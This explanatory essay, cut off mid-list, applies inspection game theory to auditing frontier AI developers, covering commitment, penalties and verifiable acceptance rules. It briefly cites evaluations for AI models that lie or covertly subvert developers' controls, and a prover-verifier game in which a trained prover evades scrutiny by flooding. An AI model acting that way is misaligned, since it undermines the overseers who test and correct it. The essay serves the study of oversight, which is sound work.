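# Designing audits of frontier AI developers as games in which the auditor commits first

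## The parties, the claims and the game

In a frontier AI audit, outsiders examine a company at the leading edge of artificial intelligence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the audit as two activities, both of which require deep and secure access to non-public information. In verification, the auditor confirms whether a particular claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power was used to train a model. In evaluation against standards, the auditor compares the company's systems and practices with its own stated policies, with regulations and with good practice in the industry.

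People in a company can find out how an auditor works and act accordingly. The auditor can plan for this with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In this game, the auditor first publishes its method of checking and commits to it. The developer then chooses whether to comply or evade.

### Who is audited, and for what

Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models and systems that are at most a year behind the best in existence, judged by their scores on a wide range of capability tests. A frontier AI developer trains such models from scratch or substantially extends what an existing one can do, for example by training it further or connecting it to software tools. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are frontier AI developers, but a firm that only builds a product on somebody else's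 model is not.

Safety tests are the most familiar thing for an auditor to check. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how testers usually give a system questions or scenarios and analyse the responses. Some tests measure the system's capabilities, in hacking or biology for instance, and others check for bad behaviour such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. After a bad result, the developer may add safeguards, disclose the behaviour or postpone the release.

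Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine much that tests of a finished product miss. This includes information security, meaning the protection of models and user data against theft and tampering. It also includes internal use, because a developer can run a powerful model without ever selling it, and people testing the public product would not find out. Auditors would also examine the company's decisions about safety, which they can trace through governance records and staff interviews.

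The claims can be narrow. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a planned assessment at OpenAI by a laboratory that studies whether AI systems covertly work against their developers. The team will ask whether training gives models an incentive to subvert the company's controls, whether evaluations can elicit such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Each question corresponds to a claim that could be false. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes this as the general design, in which the developer makes safety claims and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify them.

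Brundage and colleagues give two reasons not to leave the checking to the developer. First, a developer may not fully understand the risks of its own systems, and outside reviewers can help. Second, it has a conflict of interest, because it competes on speed and market position while also deciding when a system is too risky to release. Its safety team may come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. The game described below deals only with the conflict of interest. A developer that has honestly overlooked a flaw has nothing to conceal, and a fine cannot make it report something it does not know. Audits have to catch honest errors too, but that depends more on the auditor's skill than on strategy.

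The matter is pressing in late 2026 because companies have pledged to let outsiders in but the terms are unsettled. At the end of September, six companies signed a White House accord that includes work with an external auditor or evaluator. They have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed a month later with four assessors. These embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. The extent and duration of their access vary even within one company. Apollo Research has four months at OpenAI, while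 Transluce has six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can in many cases choose which staff the assessors speak to.

### An invented developer

In game theory, a game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Here the players are one auditor and one developer. The developer is invented, and its figures, in millions of dollars, are illustrative.

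The developer has tested a new model, and the model has failed. The developer can comply by reporting the failure and accepting the delay, or it can conceal the failure and release the model on schedule. The payoff for compliance is set at 0. Concealment brings a gain of G = 100 if nobody detects it. If the auditor detects it, the developer forfeits the gain and pays a penalty of F = 300.

The auditor chooses whether to audit. An audit costs 10 and, if there is a violation, detects it with probability d = 0.5, the detection rate. An undetected violation causes 200 in harm to the public, and detection prevents that harm. The auditor acts for the public, so its loss is the cost of any audit plus any harm from an undetected violation.

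The auditor does not count the fine as income. If it did, it would expect to collect 150 per audit from a developer that conceals, and would come out 40 ahead after subtracting the cost of the audit and the remaining expected harm. It would then do better with a developer that cheats than with one that complies.

Chance affects the outcome only when the developer conceals and the auditor audits, where the audit succeeds half the time. The developer gains 100 if the audit fails and loses 300 if it succeeds, an average of −100. The auditor loses 10 either way and another 200 from the harm if the audit fails, an average of −110.

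| Illustrative payoffs, $ million | Developer complies | Developer conceals |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor audits | auditor −10, developer 0 | auditor −110, developer −100 |
| Auditor does not audit | auditor 0, developer 0 | auditor −200, developer +100 |

The game makes several simplifying assumptions. Both players care only about average outcomes, so a developer that feared a large fine more than its expected cost would be easier to deter. The auditor never accuses a developer that has complied. The detection rate is fixed at 0.5, although a real company that controls what the auditor sees could lower it.

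### Best response and equilibrium

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the auditor is sure to audit, the developer's best response is to comply, since 0 is better than −100. If the developer is sure to comply, the auditor's best response is not to audit, which saves its 10. But if the auditor doesn't audit, the developer's best response is to conceal, and if the developer conceals, the auditor's best response is to audit, so the cycle repeats.

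A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. No cell of the table is a Nash equilibrium, because in every cell one of the players would rather switch. The game does have an equilibrium if the players may use mixed strategies, in which a player chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. For example, an auditor might roll a die to decide whether to audit. The audit rate, p, is the probability that the auditor audits a given matter in a given period.

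If p is one half, the developer faces a one-in-four chance of detection. Concealment then earns it 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 300 = 0 on average, the same as compliance, so it is indifferent between the two. If the developer conceals one failure in ten, an audit averts 0.1 × 0.5 × 200 = 10 of harm on average, which equals the audit's cost, so the auditor is indifferent between auditing and not auditing. With these two probabilities, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so they form a Nash equilibrium.

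In this equilibrium, each player's probability depends on the other player's payoffs. A larger fine would make the auditor audit less often, but the developer would still conceal one failure in ten, because that figure depends only on the cost of an audit, the detection rate and the harm.

### When one side moves first

In the equilibrium above, each player chooses without having seen the other's strategy. An auditor can instead set up a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, in which one player fixes a strategy first and the other sees it and responds. If the strategy is mixed, the follower sees the probabilities but not the result of the draw. For example, the developer knows that the audit rate is one half but not whether the auditor will come this time.

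The leader can therefore work out how the follower will respond to each strategy before choosing one. Zhang, Yue and Fang (2023), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, describe the leader's strategy as "the best response to the best response". Let r(p) be the developer's best response to an audit rate p, and let L be the auditor's expected loss, which is the cost of audits plus the harm from undetected violations. The auditor chooses the p that minimises L(p, r(p)), whereas in the simultaneous game it would take the developer's behaviour as given.

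At an audit rate of exactly one half, the developer is indifferent between complying and concealing, so both are best responses. Zhang and colleagues assume that an indifferent follower picks whichever option is better for the leader, which theorists call optimistic tie-breaking. An auditor that does not want to depend on the developer's goodwill can audit slightly more often. At a rate of 0.51, concealment loses the developer 2 on average, so complying is its only best response.

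Their paper is an early statement of the idea that AI regulation has this leader-follower structure. The regulator wants to limit the risks of AI and the firm wants a return on it. Each side's result depends on both sides' choices, and one side chooses first. They argue that the firm should lead in civil uses such as shopping recommendations, because a bad recommendation does little harm and regulators cannot easily foresee where the technology is going. In safety-critical and military uses, they say the regulator should lead, because mistakes may be irreversible and firms do not bear all of the resulting losses.

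Sorting by field alone would not settle who leads in audits of frontier developers, since the same model may recommend shoes to one customer and assist a hospital for another. Zhang and colleagues resolve this with a second criterion, under which the regulator leads once a system's capability passes a set threshold. They do not say where the threshold lies, but frontier systems presumably exceed it, since it is hard to see what purpose it would serve otherwise.

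The framework leaves out hidden information. The regulator chooses rules and standards, the firm chooses a business strategy, and the firm's conduct enters the regulator's calculation directly, as if the regulator could observe it. The model includes neither a failed test that the firm conceals nor an audit that might miss one. It justifies having the overseer move first, but an audit has to be designed for an overseer who cannot see everything.

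### Two meanings of commitment

The auditor can lead only if it is held to the strategy it has published. Game theorists call this commitment, and it means the auditor cannot later change its strategy, even when changing it would be cheaper. For example, if the published audit rate persuades the invented developer to comply, every audit costs 10 and finds nothing. The auditor would save money by quietly skipping audits, but a committed auditor still has to carry them out.

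Cryptographers also use the word "commitment", for a way of fixing data so that later changes can be detected. A public mathematical function turns a file of any length into a short string, its fingerprint. Changing a single character of the file produces a different fingerprint, and with a well-designed function nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same fingerprint. If the developer gives the auditor the fingerprint of its test results on the day of the test, the auditor can recompute the fingerprint when the results arrive and compare the two. If they differ, somebody has altered the file.

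Here, "commitment" always has its game-theoretic meaning, and "sealed record" means data fixed by a fingerprint deposited in advance. Confusing the two in a contract would be a serious mistake, because a sealed record stops the developer from rewriting old results but does not make the auditor turn up. It also doesn't show that the results were honest when the developer sealed them. Companies also call their announced intentions "commitments", but "pledge" is a better word, since a company can usually drop them when circumstances change.

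### The question for the designer

The game depends on an information asymmetry, because the developer knows that its model failed the test and the auditor does not. Anthropic says its arrangement with evaluators aims to close the gap between their understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Access narrows the gap, but an auditor with a detection rate of 0.5 still misses half of what is there. Only the auditor knows whether and where it will look next. If the developer learned in advance that no audit was coming, concealment would be worth the full 100 to it, however high the published audit rate.

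The no-profitable-evasion condition holds when the developer's expected gain from evading the audit is no greater than its expected gain from complying. Whether it holds depends on what the auditor commits to and what each side knows.

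## Deciding whether the auditor should commit first

An auditor that commits to an audit rate can no longer save money by auditing less when a developer seems to behave well, or put extra effort into a matter that starts to look bad. To see what the auditor gains in return, we can work through the invented developer's game first with both sides choosing at the same time and then with the auditor committed. All figures for this developer are still illustrative and in millions of dollars.

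### Both sides choose at once

In the equilibrium of the simultaneous game, the auditor audits half the time and the developer conceals one failure in ten. The same reasoning gives general formulas. At an audit rate p, the developer's expected gain from concealing is

(1 − pd)G − pdF = G − pd(G + F).

This is zero when p = G / (d(G + F)), which is 0.5 for the invented developer. The developer would always conceal at a lower audit rate and always comply at a higher one.

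Let q be the probability that the developer conceals, c the cost of an audit and H the harm from an undetected violation. An audit averts qdH of harm on average, so the auditor breaks even at q = c / (dH), which is 0.1 here.

The payoff table gives the auditor an expected loss of 20 whether or not it audits. If it audits, it loses 10 when the developer has complied and 110 when the developer has concealed, which averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 110 = 20. If it does not audit, it loses 200 one time in ten. Because it audits half the time, audits account for 5 of this loss. The other 15 is harm from undetected concealment. The developer conceals one failure in ten and escapes detection in three cases out of four, so the expected harm is 0.1 × 0.75 × 200 = 15.

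The auditor faces the same odds if one in ten of many developers conceals its failure, so this rate doesn't require any developer to choose at random.

### The auditor commits

Suppose the auditor instead commits to an audit rate of 0.51, which is enough to make the developer comply. There is no harm, and the auditor loses only the cost of its audits, 0.51 × 10 = 5.1. It can bring its loss as close to 5 as it likes by choosing a rate closer to 0.5. Committing therefore reduces its loss by almost 15, all of which would have been harm to the public.

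The auditor carries out nearly the same number of audits in both games, but when it commits first, the developer knows that the auditor will not audit less if the developer complies. Commitment also leaves the developer no worse off, since its expected payoff is 0 in either game. An auditor could point this out when it negotiates its terms.

However, a committed auditor loses far more by auditing slightly below the threshold rate of 0.5 than slightly above it. If it audits at a rate p below 0.5, the developer conceals every failure, and the auditor's expected loss is 10p + 200(1 − 0.5p) = 200 − 90p, which is 155.9 at p = 0.49. Just above 0.5 the loss falls to about 5, then rises slowly to 10 if the auditor always audits. The margin the auditor needs above 0.5 depends on how well it knows the developer's gain and its own detection rate.

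### Inspector leadership

The idea of letting the inspector commit first came from arms control. Game theorists began to analyse the inspection of disarmament agreements in the 1960s, and Michael Maschler proposed this method in 1966. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the work that followed, which extended to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance. It describes an inspection as a statistical test with the unusual difficulty that the person being inspected can manipulate the data.

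Much of the earlier work assumed that the inspected party would break the rules and studied how quickly or surely an inspector could detect it. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter in a book by Avenhaus and Canty, questions this assumption. In practice, the inspected party behaves legally in the vast majority of cases, and both sides want to avoid false alarms. The chapter therefore analyzes games in which the inspector credibly announces its strategy in advance, to find which strategies deter violations. In *Recursive inspection games*, Von Stengel (2016) applied this idea to inspections spread over many periods and found that a committed inspector can keep the random schedule it would have used without committing, while the inspected party complies as long as inspections remain.

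Von Stengel and Zamir also proved, for two-player games in general, that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in the simultaneous game, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The leader can commit to its part of any Nash equilibrium. The follower's part is a best response to that, so the follower will choose either that part or another strategy that gives it the same payoff. If it breaks such ties in the leader's favour, the leader gets at least its equilibrium payoff. The leader may also do better with a different strategy, as the auditor does with its rate of 0.51.

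The result depends on the leader being free to randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to rock will lose to paper, but one who commits to choosing each option a third of the time does as well as in the ordinary game.

The assumption about ties matters too. At an audit rate of exactly 0.5, a hostile developer could conceal every failure without being worse off, and the auditor would lose 155. Raising the rate to 0.51 removes that danger, and the extra auditing lowers the auditor's payoff by 0.1. This remedy fails only when the developer is indifferent whatever the auditor does, for example if it would gain nothing from concealment and face no fine.

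### The paradox of penalties

Suppose a legislature triples the fine to F = 900. In the simultaneous game, the audit rate that leaves the developer indifferent falls to 100 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.2, but the developer still conceals one failure in ten.

The public gains nothing from this, because the total loss is still 20. Audits now cost only 2, but more violations escape detection because there are fewer audits. The developer's chance of detection when it conceals is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the harm rises from 15 to 0.1 × 0.9 × 200 = 18. An auditor that commits first can lower its audit rate to just above 0.2 and still deter the developer, so the higher fine cuts its loss from about 5 to about 2.

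| Illustrative results, $ million | F = 300, simultaneous | F = 300, committed | F = 900, simultaneous | F = 900, committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit rate | 0.5 | just above 0.5 | 0.2 | just above 0.2 |
| Share of failures concealed | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cost of audits | 5 | about 5 | 2 | about 2 |
| Harm | 15 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Auditor's total loss | 20 | about 5 | 20 | about 2 |

The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument widely known in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989). He distinguishes deciding whether to carry an umbrella from deciding whether to speed, because the police can change their patrols in response to drivers, while rain does not depend on what people do about it. He says it is common to treat the speeding decision like the umbrella decision, and calls this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy.

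If he is right, a government that raises fines may be wasting its effort. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, reply that the paradox disappears when the policy-maker moves first. They add that even in a simultaneous game it holds only if the players choose among separate options rather than along a scale, and only if the change in payoffs is small enough. The invented developer illustrates the condition on size. With a fine of 50, concealment would earn it 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25 even if the auditor always audited, so it would conceal every failure. Once the fine passes 100, concealment drops to one failure in ten and stays there however high the fine goes.

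In the simultaneous game, a government that wants fewer violations would do better to make audits cheaper. If an audit cost 5 instead of 10, the developer would conceal one failure in twenty. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, uses the term "strategic incentive effect" for the general pattern that each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour.

The same trade-off arises in the training of AI models. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to solve programming problems and another to decide whether to flag the answers as wrong. In the simplest version of their theory, the equilibrium rate of auditing equals the solver's benefit from a bad answer divided by the gap between its reward for a good answer and its payoff when the auditor catches a bad one. Doubling that gap halves the rate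 of auditing but does not change the share of good answers, which depends only on the auditor's rewards.

Agarwal and colleagues deal with this by adjusting both models' rewards throughout training, and report up to 52 percent fewer hallucinations on programming benchmarks. They can do this because they control both models' rewards. An auditor of companies usually does not set the statutory fines and could hardly change them every few weeks, so committing first is the more practical remedy for an auditor.

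### How people behave in the laboratory

The paradox assumes that both sides reason very well. Rauhut suggested in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009) that the paradox might explain why many field studies had failed to find that higher punishment reduces crime, and designed an experiment to test it. Rauhut and Junker report two such experiments with 196 people at the University of Leipzig in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (2009).

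The participants first earned money in a quiz, and the experimenters split them at random into potential thieves and inspectors. In each of 30 periods, two potential thieves could steal from each other, and each had an inspector who could pay to find out whether that person had stolen. A theft brought the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 points and earned the inspector 10 if it uncovered a theft. The punishment was 6 points in half the periods and 25 in the other half. One experiment began with the low punishment and the other with the high one, so the researchers could separate the effect of punishment from that of practice.

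In equilibrium, inspectors inspect with a probability equal to the thief's gain divided by the punishment, which is 5/6 (83 percent) under the low punishment and 5/25 (20 percent) under the high one. Thieves steal half the time under both, because an inspection costs half the reward for catching a thief. In practice, inspections fell by less than predicted when the punishment rose, and thefts also fell, though they were predicted to stay the same.

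Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because they do not reason as perfectly as the theory requires. In computer simulations, they added random errors to how players learned about each other and how they made decisions, and they judge that both kinds of error affect how people behave. This is only mildly reassuring for an audit of a frontier developer, because a company with lawyers and a lot of money at stake may come closer to perfect reasoning than a volunteer playing for a few euros. The inspectors in Leipzig also decided afresh in every period, so the experiments did not test an inspector who commits first.

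A more recent experiment, *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026), found the opposite of the predicted effect on inspectors. It put 675 people into groups of three. The first member could take 1,500 points that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. The second chose the probability of detection, from 0.25 to 0.85, and higher probabilities cost more. The sanction ranged from 100 to 1,900 points. Depending on the version of the experiment, the second member chose it, the third member chose it, or a computer drew it at random. The first member saw the sanction but had to guess the probability of detection.

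When a person had chosen the sanction, the members in charge of detection set a higher probability of detection if the sanction was higher. These members earned nothing by catching a taker, so they lacked the incentive the theory relies on, and their choices do not refute the paradox. They may have cared about the charity.

The potential takers' guesses matter more for audit design. On average, their estimates of the probability of detection hardly changed with the sanction, although the real probability rose. Such an error can change whether taking seems worthwhile. At the highest sanction, a taker facing a detection probability of 0.4 would gain 0.6 × 1,500 − 0.4 × 1,900 = 140 points on average, but at 0.55 the same taker would lose 370. An auditor therefore can't rely on a developer to infer from a large fine that audits are frequent, and has to publish the audit rate if it wants the rate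 to deter.

### Evidence that costs nothing to check

Commitment sometimes has no benefit. In some situations, the informed party can show what it knows, and the other side can check it without effort. Economists call these evidence games. An agent decides which pieces of verifiable evidence to disclose, and a principal then chooses a reward. The agent can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) assumes that the agent always wants the largest possible reward, while the principal wants the reward to fit the facts. It shows that, under certain conditions on the evidence, the outcome is the same whether or not the principal commits to a reward policy in advance.

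To see why, suppose the auditor gives the developer's model a safety score from 0 to 100. There is a one-half chance that the model has passed its test and deserves 100, a one-quarter chance that the test produced no usable result and the model deserves 50, and a one-quarter chance that it has failed and deserves 0. The developer can show its report or stay silent. The auditor wants accurate scores and measures its error as the squared difference between the score it gives and the score the model deserves.

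Without commitment, the auditor gives 100 to a developer that shows a pass. If the developer is silent, the auditor knows that the developer either has no result or is hiding a failure. These are equally likely, so the auditor gives the average, 25. A developer with a failing report prefers 25 to 0, so it stays silent.

The auditor does no better here by publishing its scores in advance and committing to them. If it promised 50 for silence, which is fair to a developer with no result, a developer with a failure would also stay silent and get 50. To persuade the failing developer to show its report, the auditor would have to offer at least as much for a failure as for silence. Under that constraint, the most accurate scores are 25 for both, the same as without commitment.

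Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, extend this kind of result to a class of problems with several agents. They find that the principal gains nothing from commitment or from randomising. The inspection game has the opposite result on both counts, since the auditor saves almost 15 by committing to a random strategy. The results differ because of the cost of checking. In an evidence game, the auditor pays nothing after the developer has made its choice, so it has no reason to go back on its announcement. In the inspection game, the auditor has to pay for each inspection, so it would rather not inspect if it expects compliance.

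The inspection game's own formulas lead to the same conclusion. The auditor loses c/d in the simultaneous game and (c/d) × G/(G + F) when committed, so commitment is worth

(c/d) × F/(G + F).

For the invented developer, commitment is worth 20 × 300/400 = 15. It would be worth 1.5 if an audit cost 1 instead of 10, and nothing if audits were free. The formula holds as long as an audit is worth its cost when the developer is certain to conceal, and some audit rate is high enough to deter concealment.

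Most of a frontier AI audit resembles an inspection more than an evidence game. A developer can show the auditor a test that its model passed, but it has no document proving that the model failed no others. Somebody has to search for failed tests, which takes skilled people and time. The same applies to claims about how staff use a model internally. Other claims come closer to an evidence game. If a developer says that an outside laboratory has tested its model, it can produce the laboratory's signed report, and the auditor can confirm the signature with almost no effort.

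The boundary between evidence and costly checking is not always sharp. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that one can solve certain models of costly checking by analysing a related game with evidence. This method helps find the best policy, but the checks remain costly. An auditor can require the developer to produce whatever evidence is cheap to verify and commit to an audit rate for the rest, where commitment is needed.

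### Commitment against flexibility

The theorem on leadership compares leading with moving simultaneously, but an auditor may also be able to wait and see what the developer does. This works only if the auditor can see the violation. For instance, if a company releases a model without the safety report it promised, anyone can notice that the report is missing, though finding out what the company left out may take an investigation.

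Inspection theorists had largely ignored this possibility. Avenhaus and colleagues reason that an inspector can credibly announce a strategy, while someone who plans to break the law cannot. Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, answer that the offender can just carry out the violation without announcing anything. If the result is visible and irreversible, like an oil spill, the authority will have to respond. They consider violations of varying size and assume that detection undoes part of the harm, which gives the authority a reason to investigate after the violation.

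Extending the example shows the trade-off. Suppose the developer can leave out either a whole safety report or a minor part of it. Leaving out the whole report gains the developer 100 and causes harm of 200, as before, and the fine is 300. Leaving out the minor part gains it 40 and causes harm of 15, and the fine is 120. Either omission is visible, but the developer keeps its gain unless an audit establishes what is missing. An audit still costs 10 and succeeds half the time.

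With these fines, the auditor should commit first. If it waits, it will audit a large omission, because the audit averts 100 of harm on average, but ignore a small one, because an audit would avert only 7.5. The developer foresees this, so it makes the small omission, which earns it 40, rather than the large one, which would lose it 100 on average. The auditor then loses 15. If the auditor instead commits to auditing every matter at a rate just above 0.5, the developer gains from neither omission, and the auditor loses only about 5.

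Now let the fines be 50 and 20. Even if the auditor always audits, a large omission earns the developer 25 and a small one earns it 10, so the developer makes the large one and the auditor loses 110. If the auditor waits, the developer still prefers the small omission, because the small one earns it 40 without an audit and the large one earns it 25 with one. The auditor then loses 15, so it is much better off not committing first.

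Leshem and Tabbach reach the same conclusion in a more general model. When sanctions are low, an authority that commits first can do little to deter violations, but an offender that moves first will hold back to avoid attracting attention. The authority should commit first if the cost of more thorough enforcement rises only slowly. In that case, an authority that waited would respond strongly to the size of the violation, so an offender could get much more lenient treatment by reducing its violation slightly.

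They suggest that their model may help explain what happened in Mexico's campaign against drug trafficking, which President Felipe Calderón began at the end of 2006. The government committed to stricter enforcement, and violence increased in the following years. They argue that criminals who had limited their activity to avoid provoking the authorities no longer had that reason to hold back. This is one possible explanation, and they do not test it against others.

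The conflict between commitment and flexibility depends on Leshem and Tabbach's stated assumption that the authority can commit only to a uniform policy, which applies the same effort to every level of violation. An auditor that can commit to a more detailed rule may get the benefits of both. With the higher fines in the example, it could commit to auditing every matter with an omission, large or small, and no others. A small omission would then give the developer an average payoff of 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 120 = −40, so the developer would make none. The auditor would never have to audit, and its loss would be 0.

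A commitment to respond to violations works only for violations that the auditor can see. The auditor can't respond to a concealed test failure, so for hidden violations it should commit to a fixed audit rate. For visible violations, it should commit to a response if the fine is high enough to deter them. Otherwise, it should stay free to concentrate on the worst cases.

### Signs that commitment is failing

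In the simultaneous game, one audit in twenty finds a concealed failure, since the developer conceals a tenth of its failures and an audit detects half of those. Under a commitment that works, audits should find honest mistakes but no deliberate concealment, so even one proven case needs an explanation. The developer may have had more to gain than the auditor thought, expected a lower chance of detection, or doubted that the auditor would keep to its published rate. An auditor can check for such doubt in advance by asking the developer's staff how often they expect an audit and comparing their answers with the published rate.

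A clean record is less informative. If each audit had a one-in-twenty chance of finding something, the auditor would need 59 audits without a finding before the chance of such a run fell below 5 percent. With one test failure a month and an audit rate of 0.51, those audits would take more than nine years. An auditor unable to find anything would also have a clean record. The number of audits is much quicker to check. If an auditor has committed to a rate of 0.51 but has audited only 30 of the last 100 matters, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the developer has good reason to stop believing the published rate.

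## Fixing what counts as proof before the evidence arrives

Committing to an audit rate obliges the auditor to carry out audits, but the auditor still has to judge what it finds. If it decides what counts as proof only after seeing the developer's evidence, the developer can influence that decision. The auditor can prevent this by publishing an acceptance rule before it sees the evidence, specifying what evidence will lead it to accept a claim.

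Computer scientists have studied such rules since the 1980s as games between a verifier, which decides whether to accept a claim, and a prover, which wants the verifier to accept it. In an audit, the auditor is the verifier and the developer is the prover. A rule is complete if a prover with a true claim can always satisfy the verifier, and sound if no prover can get a false claim accepted. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a rule that accepts every claim is complete and one that rejects every claim is sound.

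### The prover-verifier game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets up this game between two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. The verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question about an input, such as whether a picture contains a certain pattern. It is trustworthy but not powerful enough to work out the answer alone. The prover is more powerful and sends the verifier a message about the input, always arguing for "yes", whether or not that is correct. Their goals therefore align when the correct answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no".

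Let x be the input, y the correct answer, z the prover's message, and v(y | x, z) the probability that the verifier assigns to y. Each player tries to minimise an average loss:

verifier's loss = average of −log v(y | x, z)

prover's loss = average of −log v(yes | x, z)

A player's loss is 0 if the verifier is certain of the answer the player wants. The loss grows without limit as the probability the verifier assigns to that answer approaches 0.

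A problem instance is an input and its correct answer. In an audit, the input might be a particular test and a particular release, and the correct answer would be whether the developer's claim about them is true. Each player chooses a single strategy for all possible instances. The verifier's strategy is its acceptance rule, and the prover's is a way of choosing messages.

### Eight orders of play

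The players can choose their strategies at the same time or one after the other, and they can learn the instance before, between or after these choices, which gives eight possible orders. A protocol is an acceptance rule together with a prover strategy that satisfies it. For each order, Anil and colleagues ask whether every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, and whether every equilibrium is a complete and sound protocol. The second question matters most to an auditor, because if some equilibria are not complete and sound, the players may settle into one of them.

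| Order of play | Every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium | Every equilibrium is complete and sound | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, instance | yes | yes | none |
| Verifier, instance, prover | yes | yes | none |
| Both together, instance | yes | no | coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, instance | no | no | flooding |
| Prover, instance, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier |
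| Instance, both together | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Instance, verifier, prover | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Instance, prover, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier |

In both orders that work, the verifier chooses its strategy before the instance arrives, and the prover may choose its own before or after seeing the instance. This suits audits, because a developer usually knows its test results before it decides how to present them.

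### Why a verifier that leads chooses a sound rule

The proof assumes that at least one complete and sound rule exists. Suppose the verifier has chosen such a rule and the prover sends a valid proof whenever the claim is true. The verifier makes no mistakes, so it cannot do better. The prover cannot do better either, because every true claim is already accepted and no message would get a false one accepted. The protocol is therefore an equilibrium.

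Now suppose the verifier leads with a flawed rule. If the rule is incomplete, the prover cannot get some true claim accepted, and the verifier will sometimes wrongly reject that claim. If the rule is unsound, some message would get a false claim accepted. The prover sees the rule and sends that message, so the verifier will sometimes wrongly accept that claim. The verifier could have avoided either loss by leading with the complete and sound rule, since the prover would have responded with valid proofs. A flawed rule therefore cannot be part of an equilibrium.

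This last step depends on the order of play. A verifier that moves first can count on the prover to adapt to a better rule. In the simultaneous game, the verifier has to take the prover's strategy as given, so a better rule may not help if the prover isn't sending anything worth checking.

### What goes wrong in the other orders

If the verifier knows the instance before it chooses a rule, it can choose "always say yes" when the answer is yes and "always say no" when it is no. Anil and colleagues call this the trivial verifier. It is right about that instance, but it ignores the prover's message and would be useless on another instance. The counterpart in an audit is a verdict the auditor reaches before looking at the evidence. A human auditor who does this is worse off than the trivial verifier, because they don't know the correct answer and have to rely on the company's reputation or a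 hunch. A warning sign is that the auditor cannot name any evidence that would have changed their verdict.

Flooding can occur if the prover chooses first. Suppose true and false claims are equally common. If the prover commits to informative messages, the verifier learns to recognise every false claim and gives it a probability of 0, which makes the prover's loss infinite. If the prover sends the same message every time, the verifier can only give each claim a probability of one half. The prover's loss is then 1 (with logarithms to base 2), so it does better by telling the verifier nothing.

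This result depends on the logarithm, which makes certain rejection infinitely bad. A developer that cared only about its average chance of acceptance would be indifferent here, since that chance is one half either way. But flooding can still help the developer if the auditor has to give a plain yes or no. If 70 percent of a developer's claims are true, and the auditor accepts any claim that seems more likely true than false, it accepts 70 percent of the claims when the evidence is informative and all of them when it isn't. If only 30 percent were true, the auditor would reject every claim when the evidence was uninformative, so the developer would do better to be informative. Flooding is therefore most dangerous when the auditor already tends to trust the developer.

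In practice, a developer moves first when it designs its own safety report and the auditor then has to interpret it. If the auditor has already published a list of the evidence it needs and rejects any claim without it, the developer gains nothing by adding extra material. Flooding the auditor with material would show up as a growing number of documents that meet few of the list's requirements.

The coordination problem arises when both players choose at once. The prover has no reason to send good messages if the verifier ignores them all, and the verifier has no reason to read messages that are worthless. Neither can improve matters alone. For example, an auditor that expects only publicity material from a developer may stop reading what it sends, and the developer then has no reason to prepare anything better. This can be detected by comparing how often the auditor accepts well-documented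 and poorly documented claims. If the rates are the same, the evidence is not affecting its decisions. An auditor that commits first can solve the problem by announcing what evidence would persuade it.

### An acceptance rule for one claim

Suppose the invented developer says, "This hacking test was run on the model that was released." The claim matters because a pass by some other version is weak evidence about the one customers are using. But it is vague, because developers often adjust a model after testing, for example by compressing it to make it cheaper to run, and people could disagree about whether it is still the same model. The auditor should first narrow the claim to "customers are using exactly the model files and settings that we tested".

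The simplest rule would be to accept the claim if the head of testing signs a statement. The rule is complete, because an honest head of testing can always sign, but it is unsound, because a dishonest one can sign too.

The auditor could instead repeat the test on the released model and accept the claim if every answer matches the original record. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may give different answers the second time, and the rule would then reject a true claim. If the auditor required only a similar overall score, a different model with a similar score could pass, and the rule would be unsound again.

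A better rule uses fingerprints, the short strings that change whenever a file changes. The auditor accepts the claim only if

- it has itself computed the fingerprint of the model files and settings on the test machines, at the start and end of the test;
- it has itself computed the fingerprint of the files and settings that customers use, on machines that it selected;
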